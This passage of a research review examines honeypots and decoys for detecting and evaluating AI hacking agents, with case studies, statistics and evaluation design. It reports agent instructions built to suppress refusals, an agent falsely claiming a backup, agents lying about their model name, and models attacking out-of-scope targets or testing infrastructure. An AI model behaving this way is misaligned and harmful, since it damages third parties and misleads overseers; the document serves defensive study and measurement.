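The rest of Clark's evidence is weaker:

- The attacker's code was full of comments explaining each step. This suggests that a model wrote the code, but a person could have generated it in advance.
- The attacker acted on the planted text in sessions weeks apart. This could be strong evidence, but Clark doesn't reveal the text or the action, so nobody else can assess it.
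- The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from technical documentation, which a model might repeat from its training data. It is also a working wallet, so the operator may simply have supplied it.

Comments in an agent's code are also an unreliable record of events. In one comment, the attacker claimed to have already backed up the data it was about to delete, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a key it never saved, so paying the ransom could not have recovered them.

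Clark slightly overstates the case by saying a language model drove the operation from end to end. The attacker had the database's administrator password from the start, and Sysdig doesn't know where it came from. A person may have supplied it and chosen the target.

The case also shows that running a honeypot risks helping an attacker reach other people's systems. The attacker used the Langflow server in its attack on the database, and a honeypot that blocked outgoing traffic might have prevented that. But an agent can treat blocked traffic as a sign of a honeypot, as the Pennsylvania State agent did.

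*Catching AI red teamers in the wild using reverse prompt injection*, from daily.dev, describes a less certain example, in which a visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes and kept changing its tools and strategy.

### Attacks on AI services

Many newer honeypots imitate AI services. They record attacks *on* AI, most of which don't require AI. Running a language model costs money, so people look for unprotected ones to use for free, and a simple script can search for them. Zenity Labs' *Threat actors are already scanning for your AI deployments and middleware* describes scanners that sent simple prompts to companies' own AI servers to find out which models the servers ran. Including such visitors would greatly exaggerate the number of AI attackers.

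*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) is the most systematic measurement. The researchers built a honeypot that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, which doesn't ask for a password by default. The honeypot had no model behind it and sent prepared replies, with delays added to match those of a real model. They ran two copies of a basic version and two of a more flexible one, split between a commercial cloud and a university network.

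In 84 days, the four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

| What the visitor tried to do | Share of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Find out which models or software version the server had | 79% |
| Get an answer from a model | 19% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 1% |

Most prompts were trivial, such as a request to multiply 7 by 8. The last group was small but contained many of the clearest attacks. Some visitors misused the download function to try to read password files and cloud keys. Others tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, or to create models that would show their users requests for Bitcoin.

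The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single copy, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent two or three. About two thirds of the addresses contacted only one of the four copies. These could belong to many separate visitors, or to a few who used many addresses. Some visitors were probably harmless, since research projects and search engines also scan the internet for exposed servers.

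Elzer and colleagues saw a few visitors offer the fake model access to tools for reading files or contacting other machines, as a harness would. But nobody used the model to direct attacks on third parties.

That may be because attackers could detect the honeypot. The basic version gave the same reply to every prompt, so it failed the arithmetic test. The flexible version could do simple sums and repeat phrases, but it had no rule for reversing a random string of letters, which more than 1,500 requests required. An attacker who checked the answers before sending any real work would have left. These attackers used simple questions to test for a language model, much as Palisade did.

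### The captured instructions

During the same summer, an attacker's software connected to a honeypot that the security company Symantec had set up to pose as an unprotected AI service, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The software treated the honeypot as a real model and sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent. Elzer and colleagues never saw an attacker try this.

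A harness has to send the agent's instructions to the model it uses, so whoever runs that model can read them all. An attacker who uses a stranger's model doesn't have to pay for one or risk a ban, but reveals the whole plan to that stranger.

The instructions told the model to scan for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install mining software. They defined about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Other parts were meant to prevent refusals. One described reading secret keys as ordinary programming work, and another told the model that it was a companion devoted to the operator and that refusing would be a betrayal.

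A day later, the model received a request from another address to decode a hidden script. The script installed mining software and seemed to target servers for security cameras.

The operators called the mode that didn't require human approval "Skynet". The agent's instructions contain only what its operators wanted it to do, although TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes it as rogue.

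These instructions largely avoid the base-rate problem because people can recognise them without a statistical test. But they show only what the operators planned. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the honeypot didn't run any of the attacker's tools. The 100,000 steps are an upper limit, and no public evidence shows that the agent came near it. According to TechRadar, Symantec also doesn't say how many attackers it saw or whether the agent broke into anything.

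The more than 127,000 requests that Symantec logged can't all be counted as AI attacks, because most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and checks for exposed configuration files, which scripts can do.

Using AI and targeting it are separate questions, and an attacker may do either, both or neither:

| | Target is an AI service | Target is something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that the attacker uses AI | Symantec's captured agent; JADEPUFFER's break-in to Langflow | JADEPUFFER's attack on the database; Palisade's detections, if they are real |
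| No such evidence | Most visitors to the fake Ollama servers | Nearly all of Palisade's traffic |

### Identifying the model and harness

A defender who has caught an agent will also want to know which model it runs on, because Tracebit's October study found that traps that stop one model may fail against another. Investigators sometimes find this out by luck. In one campaign, an attacker accidentally exposed files showing that it used DeepSeek with a harness called Hermes Agent.

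*Say Shibboleth* describes a way to find out without relying on luck. Its authors include Reworr and Pasquini, who had worked on Palisade's honeypot and on Mantis. The paper's name comes from a biblical story in which guards recognised enemies by how they pronounced a word.

The researchers built fake services that offer something valuable, such as access keys for electrical substations, to visitors who complete plausible paperwork. To get the keys, an agent has to state which model it runs on and write a few short texts, such as a note on how to undo a planned change. The name it gives and its writing style are both clues the defender can use to identify the model. Software compares short sequences of letters in the texts with samples from known models.

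The harness leaves different clues. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so an agent's attempt to log in with the shortened password reveals that its harness cut it. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once.

The researchers tested 15 models on tasks that ranged from finding weaknesses to stealing data:

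| Evidence used | Test | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated name | 15 models | 84–90% |
| Writing style | 15 models | 36–54% |
| Name, or style if no valid name | 15 models | 90–92% |
| Harness behaviour | 4 harnesses | 92% |
| Stated name, agents told to lie | 6 models | 8% |
| Writing style, agents told to lie | 6 models | 77% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right 7% of the time, so writing style does carry information about which model an agent runs on. But most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their names. The results barely changed on a harness or a type of task that the software had no samples from.

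Agents sometimes gave false names, even when nobody had told them to lie. About a third of runs included at least one false name, often that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. One agent running on Grok 4.6 introduced itself 123 times under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings. The researchers therefore listed the common false names in advance and accepted the first name that wasn't on the list. That name was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name the agent gave.

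An operator can defeat this with a sentence in the prompt. Agents told to give a particular false name did so in 92% of runs. The researchers therefore trusted a name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise identified the model by its writing style. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79%.

But all three false names in the test belonged to models outside the 15, so the remedy rejected them automatically. An attacker using GLM-5.3 who claimed to be DeepSeek would get past it. The 77% figure for style may also be too high, because it covers only six models doing one task. On the same trap, style alone was right only 51–54% of the time across all 15 models. The tests didn't include agents told to imitate another model's style.

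The 92% for harnesses has a similar weakness. The published percentages are consistent with 72 runs in total, 27 of them on Claude Code, which had the best result. Only Claude Opus 5 ran on Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the harness's effect from the model's. The other three harnesses combined had a figure of about 89%.

None of these tests included scripts or people. They measure how well the method tells agents apart once a visitor is known to be an agent, so the 92% figure doesn't apply to Palisade's problem of finding the agents in the first place.

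### Whether planted instructions still work

*Say Shibboleth* also compared its paperwork with the older method of planting an instruction, testing both on five models. The models gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs with the paperwork, but in none of 30 runs with an injected message asking for the name.

The agents still reacted to the message, sending 27 replies to the address it gave that were either empty or used a false name. A honeypot might therefore still detect many current agents this way if it only has to test whether a visitor can read.

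The drawback is that the agents notice. In the runs the researchers could analyse, every agent that saw the injected message called it a prompt injection, and 12 of 21 then called the server a honeypot or trap. They carried on attacking, like the models in the Honeyquest study, but told their operators what they had found. One recommended warning other agents about the server. No agent treated the request for a model name in the paperwork as hostile during the attack.

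These results suggest that Palisade's method has become easier for attackers to discover, but it may still work. Publishing the newer traps will make them easier to recognise too. The researchers expect this, and have built a system in which AI models design new traps, attack them and answer questions about what made the models suspicious.

The researchers have also put a few traps on the open internet. One recorded an agent that apparently ran on DeepSeek-V4.1 with DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the tests. The researchers had no writing samples from that model, so they almost certainly identified the agent by the name it gave.

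### What honeypots can't measure

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (May 2026) wrote that policymakers had no empirical basis for assessing the threat from attacking agents. They recommended that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents. That would help, but even many detections wouldn't directly show what share of attacks use AI.

In the notation used earlier, if a honeypot flags a share r of all attempts, the true share from agents is

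π = (r − f)/(s − f).

In Palisade's data, the share flagged as AI agents (r) is about one in a million. If the test caught one agent in ten (s) and had no false alarms, the true share would be about ten in a million. If the false alarm rate (f) were also one in a million, the true share would be zero. Palisade tried its method on its own agents, but nobody has measured s or f for the mixture of visitors a real honeypot gets.

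Even a correct estimate of π would measure only the share of attempts, not the share of attackers or damage. One address on Palisade's dashboard made 156,368 attempts, but an agent that logs in once and takes over the server counts as a single attempt.

Honeypots on the open internet also mostly attract attackers who will break into any weak server. An attacker who has chosen a particular company has no reason to visit a random server. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that they may therefore have missed more advanced attackers.

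Careful attackers may also leave before they reach the planted text. The agent in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* rejected suspicious hosts before trying to break in. A honeypot that an attacker leaves this early records only a short visit that looks like routine scanning. Agents that stay long enough for researchers to identify them are probably less careful than average, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how the best attackers respond to decoys.

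AI companies can see some of the attacks that honeypots miss. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure isn't comparable with Palisade's 14 detections, because it includes people who only asked a model for help. But it suggests that Palisade's low count reflects the limits of the honeypot as much as the rarity of AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's count is also incomplete, because it covers only the accounts that the company caught using its own models. It excludes attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

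Finally, honeypot records usually can't distinguish a criminal from a researcher, because their commands may look the same. Security researchers test attack tools on the open internet, and an agent can leave its test environment by mistake, as ARTEX did when it broke into WorkOS. @IT describes the five visits in which NebuSec's ArtexPot ran code, which could have come from people testing the tools or the traps. To find out who was responsible, investigators need other evidence, such as a ransom demand, a payment or the use of the same servers in an attack on a real victim.

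## Designing and scoring a test that contains decoys

On a practice network, a tester can run the same agent many times and change one thing at a time. This shows whether a repair, a decoy or a warning affected the agent, and how well the agent adapted. Someone who runs a honeypot on the open internet can't make this comparison, because they can't replay an attack without the honeypot.

### Four matched conditions

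A test of adaptability needs at least four versions of the same network:

| Version | Expected weakness | Decoys | Agent's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Present | None | Standard |
| Repaired | Removed | None | Standard |
| Decoy | Removed | Present | Standard |
| Announced | Removed | Present | Standard, plus a sentence saying that decoys exist |

The expected weakness, such as an old service with a published exploit, is one an agent could exploit by following a write-up. Every version also has a second way in that is harder to find. The model, harness and budget stay the same throughout.

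Comparing the open and repaired networks shows how well the agent copes when the routine attack fails. Comparing the repaired and decoy networks shows the effect of adding decoys to a repair. *Optional Traps* couldn't measure this effect because its repaired service had no second way in.

Comparing the decoy and announced networks shows how the agent's behaviour changes when it is told that some assets are fake. The announcement shouldn't describe the decoys, because giving the agent a list of known signs like the one in *Rouxii* would mostly test whether it can apply the list.

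A fifth version, with the announcement but no decoys, would show whether a warning alone makes the agent avoid real targets. The Tularosa experiment on human attackers included such a group.

Having the second way in also makes the test safer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that a setup error had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A tester who removes a weakness can accidentally make a task impossible, so someone should complete the task on the repaired network by the intended route before the model is tested.

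### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Contact rate | Runs in which the agent touches a decoy ÷ all runs with decoys |
| Recognition rate | Runs in which the agent names a decoy before touching it ÷ all runs with decoys |
| Contact after recognition | Runs in which the agent names a decoy and then touches it ÷ runs in which it names one first |
| Warning time | Time of the first critical action − time of the first decoy alert |
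| Recovery rate | Runs in which the agent finds another working route ÷ runs in which it meets a closed one |
| Cost per success | Spending on all runs ÷ number of successful runs |
| Scope violation rate | Runs in which the agent attempts something out of scope ÷ all runs |
| False success rate | Runs in which the agent reports a success that didn't happen ÷ all runs |

Contact doesn't always harm the attacker. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, added fake hints, pages and flags to web hacking challenges without changing the real weakness. They ran three models through the full set of traps:

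| Model | Runs that touched a decoy | Solved after touching one | Solved without touching one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek touched decoys most often but solved just as many challenges when it did. GPT-OSS usually failed after touching one, and spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about 4 for the other two models. A test should therefore record how long an agent spends on a decoy as well as whether it touches one.

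These figures may exaggerate the harm, because an agent that can't find the real weakness has more time to try decoys. Comparing the same challenge with and without traps avoids this problem. The most damaging kinds of trap typically reduced GPT-OSS's number of solutions by between half and two thirds.

GPT-OSS did much worse than DeepSeek against traps, though their scores without traps were almost the same, at 23 and 24 out of 55. A tester who had seen only those scores would have had no reason to expect the difference. Golinelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models with more ordinary skill resist traps better.

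Recognition counts only if the agent names the right asset, without prompting, before touching it. Asking the agent afterwards isn't a good substitute. In Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers revisited the run in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

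After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An agent that correctly identifies a canary when asked might likewise use it during a run.

The same method could improve decoy tests. Comparing agents that identify decoys with agents that don't shows only a correlation between recognition and contact, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A tester could save a run just before the agent reaches a canary key, add a note to half the copies saying that the key is fake, and count how many agents in each group use it. Any difference would be an effect of knowing that the key is fake.

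If the agent takes a critical action without ever touching a decoy, the defender gets no warning, so the run's warning time should count as zero. Leaving such runs out would make the decoys look better than they are.

Measures of time, effort and cost can mislead in a similar way if a tester counts only successful runs. If a trap made every slow run fail and did not affect the quick ones, the average successful run would look quicker and cheaper with the trap than without it. Tracebit measured the time to the first objective only in runs that reached one, and Golinelli and colleagues measured extra effort only in runs that still found the flag. Cost per success avoids this problem by including spending on failed runs, but testers should report it beside the cost per run because a low success rate can inflate it.

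A tester should count attempted scope violations. AISI used a language model to look through its cyber tests for actions that were out of scope or broke the rules. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates are probably higher, because the reviewing model could miss attempts. When AISI asked the tested models about these actions, the models called the actions wrong less than half the time, so testers can't rely on self-reports alone.

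Scoring should also account for severity. Järviniemi and colleagues divided out-of-scope attacks into five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of simulated runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When Mythos 5 stopped earlier, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. A tester who counted only completed attacks could therefore credit a model with good behaviour when the sandbox had blocked it.

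To detect false success reports, a grader has to check what happened on the network. If the defence moves the agent to a shadow copy of the application, the grader has to check the copy and the real application separately, as Roh and colleagues did. AgentLSD let agents check a flag during the run and keep looking if it was wrong. This is useful for measuring wasted effort, but a real intruder can't check a flag this way, so a test of false reports should not tell agents whether a flag is correct until the run ends.

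### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs an agent 40 times on the decoy network, which contains one canary. In 24 runs, the agent names the canary as a possible decoy before touching it. These are the results:

| | Touched the canary | Left it alone | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named it first | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Didn't name it | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| All runs | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The recognition rate is 24/40 (60%), and the contact rate is 30/40 (75%). Contact after recognition is 18/24 (75%), and the agent also touched the canary in 12 of the 16 runs in which it didn't name it (75%), so recognition made no difference to the contact rate in these runs. Without that comparison, the 18/24 figure could suggest that the agent recklessly ignores its suspicions.

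Forty runs are too few to show that recognition never matters. The true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. A tester would need about 85 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 55%. AISI has released a tool called optstop that adds runs where results are uncertain and stops when the results are precise or stable enough. This needs fewer runs than testing every condition equally often.

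In 30 of the 40 runs, the agent also tries the repaired service and finds it closed. It finds another working route in 12 of those 30, so the recovery rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other ten runs don't count because the agent never tried the repaired service. Dividing by all 40 would give 30% and understate how well the agent adapts.

The tester should also read the 18 runs in which the agent didn't recover. An agent that repeats the same exploit for an hour has a different problem from one that tries three sensible alternatives and runs out of money.

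### What can distort the scores

A weak agent can make any defence look good. Using only tasks that the agent can usually complete on the open network avoids this problem. Golinelli and colleagues left out four of their 11 challenges because the models almost never solved them.

Selecting tasks this way introduces a smaller error. An agent that solves a challenge 80% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of solving it five times in a row. If the tester picks the challenge because of that perfect score, the agent will probably do worse next time even without a trap. The tester should therefore choose the tasks first, then rerun the open version for the comparison.

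A tester should report refusals separately for each version, because they are neither successful defences nor failures to adapt. If an agent refuses in 2 of 40 runs on the repaired network and 10 of 40 on the decoy network, the decoys probably caused some of the refusals. If it refuses equally often on both, the task is the more likely cause. Some models refuse too often to be tested. Anthropic had given Tracebit an exemption for Claude Opus but not for Claude Fable, whose safeguards completely prevented testing, according to Cox. A tester can ask the developer for an exemption, but must then make clear that ordinary users face safeguards the test left out.

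A short time limit can make a delay look like prevention. In Tracebit's October tests, agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries and in none of the 70 runs with all the traps. After two hours, the totals had risen to 70 of 71 and 13 of 70. Testers should therefore report successes over time and how many runs reached the time limit. Golinelli and colleagues tried a 15-minute limit, found it too short for some models and doubled it.

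Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, an agent may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are simulated, because it expects no real harm, but may be more careful than usual if it thinks someone is testing its behaviour. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the Hugging Face break-in, describes a run in which GLM 5.2 decided that it was in an artificial test of its capabilities, then tried creative attacks outside its scope.

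Suspicion of a test can also inflate the recognition rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. An agent that thinks everything is fake hasn't recognised a particular decoy, so the tester should count only remarks about that decoy. Those remarks may also be inconsistent. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that Astra often called the same target both real and simulated within one run. The tester should therefore record what the agent last wrote before touching the decoy.

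Running real software instead of having a model invent the replies should reduce this suspicion. The tester can also compare runs in which the agent expresses suspicion with the rest, but an agent that expresses none may still suspect a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the test's purpose, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. AISI's automatic tools also missed some of Astra's remarks, so people should check a sample by hand.

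When every agent scores zero, a test can't show which one adapts best. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders will keep ranges challenging as attackers improve, because both sides use the same models. But attackers already scored zero on several of the team's own defended networks. Partial credit helps distinguish between agents that fail the full task. Ghanem recommends dividing a task into checkpoints, and Cox sorted cloud attacks into five tiers, from useful reconnaissance to full compromise.

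When a model solves a challenge every time, measuring its effort can reveal a trap's effect that the success rate misses. Gemma solved one database challenge in all five attempts with or without a trap, but a fake error page added 39 turns to a solution that normally took about 10.

Finally, a model may avoid decoys because it remembers them from training. Golinelli and colleagues wrote new challenges, kept them unpublished until the trials were over, and generated a fresh flag for each attempt. This works for a first test, but anyone who repeats it after publication needs new decoys.

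### What Honeyval can add

Some of these checks are easy to automate. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tests honeypots using 16 small web applications, such as a login service and a shopping cart. Each has a secure version, a version with a real flaw, and a specification that a language model uses to imitate the application. The agent gets a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password, and can spend up to $10 per run. The standard instructions allow it to report a honeypot and leave.

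In the main task, the agent attacks the imitation. In a control task, the same agent attacks the two real versions, which measures its hacking skill and how often it mistakes a real application for a honeypot. Another control task measures how faithfully the imitation responds to ordinary requests.

The agents identified the model-run honeypots in 24% of runs on average, but they nearly always recognised the simple honeypots that followed fixed rules. They sent a mean of 78.5 requests to the model-run honeypots and 30.7 to the simple ones.

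Detection rates can't be interpreted without false alarm rates, so a test needs real applications as well as honeypots. In one comparison, Google's Gemini CLI flagged 33% of the honeypots as honeypots, but also 26% of the real applications. If half of its targets were honeypots, only 0.33/(0.33 + 0.26), or 56%, of the targets it flagged would be honeypots, compared with 50% if it flagged targets at random.

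The controls also show what a honeypot loses when its operator gives it an extra job:

| Honeypot's instructions | Requests per run | Detected | Ordinary tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also persuade the attacker that it is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |
| Also try prompt injection | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |

Honeypots that used prompt injection also put injected text in their replies to harmless requests, so a real customer's agent might have read those instructions too. A test containing only attacks wouldn't have revealed this problem.

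Vero and colleagues also measured whether a warning reduces hacking skill. On real applications with a flaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 55% to 69% when it was told about possible honeypots, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91% to 89%. They found no consistent pattern across four agents. In Tracebit's June benchmark, by contrast, a warning prevented most full compromises. The results may differ because a Honeyval agent has a single assigned target, while Tracebit's agents could pass over suspicious secrets and look elsewhere.

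Honeyval has only one target, which limits what it can measure. The tester sends the agent straight to the honeypot, so contact is certain. The agent also has no other route to find, so the test can't measure recovery.

Even a long interaction is hard to interpret. Nobody can complete the attack on these honeypots, so 100 requests could mean that the honeypot is convincing or that the agent doesn't know when to stop. The best comparison would be the number of requests the same agent sends to the secure real version, where it can't succeed either. Vero and colleagues instead compare the numbers with those for rule-based honeypots.

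Honeyval is therefore most useful for developing honeypots and checking how well agents identify them. The four-network test is a better measure of adaptability because its agents have to choose among targets and can recover from a mistake. Honeyval doesn't cover large untargeted campaigns, and Vero and colleagues warn that expert human attackers might behave differently.

### Publishing decoys or keeping them secret

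If a tester publishes the decoys, other researchers can repeat the test and look for mistakes, but attackers can also learn from the decoys and future models may train on them. Agents may also recognise the test. During the real Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents recognised that they were working in ExploitGym, a well-known public evaluation.

Vero and colleagues released Honeyval's code and acknowledge that criminals could use it to build agents that spot honeypots. They consider the risk limited, partly because spotting a honeypot harms nobody directly. This understates the risk to a company whose honeypot is its only source of alerts, although an attacker usually has to contact a honeypot to identify it, which can itself trigger an alert.

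Keeping the decoys secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they were realistic, whether the tester chose them because they worked, or whether the tester changed them after seeing the results. This is a bigger problem when the tester sells the defence.

Rotating decoys solve part of this problem. AgentLSD builds its traps from templates, using a random seed to fill in details such as file names and addresses. The same seed always produces the same traps. A tester could publish the templates and scoring code but keep the seed secret until the test is over. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed beforehand would let others confirm that the tester hadn't switched it. *Optional Traps* fixed its protocol before its main experiment, but without an outside timestamp, so readers can't independently verify when it was fixed.

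Changing a decoy's details leaves its pattern recognisable. For example, one AgentLSD template is a message that an admin area "can be reached at" some address, with a suggestion to check it. A model that has learned to associate that wording with decoys can ignore the message whatever the address is. Testers therefore also need to hold out whole types of decoy that they never publish.

Comparing how often a model touches published and held-out decoys can show how much it has learned from publication. Suppose a new model touches 20% of the published decoys and 60% of the held-out ones. It may have learned the published set, or the held-out decoys may be more tempting. If a model trained before publication touches both sets about equally often, learning is the more likely explanation.

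Someone outside the testing organisation should still be able to inspect held-out decoys. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at both organisations read the full transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident and gave a larger group redacted versions. AISI is also sharing access with METR, an independent evaluator. A similar arrangement would let an auditor check a vendor's decoys without making them public.

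Held-out decoys won't stay secret forever. Testing a model over the internet sends the decoys to the company that runs the model, so the tester needs an agreement that the company won't train on them. The tester should still replace them from time to time.

A company can use published results to decide which types of decoy to plant on its real network, without including those decoys in any test.
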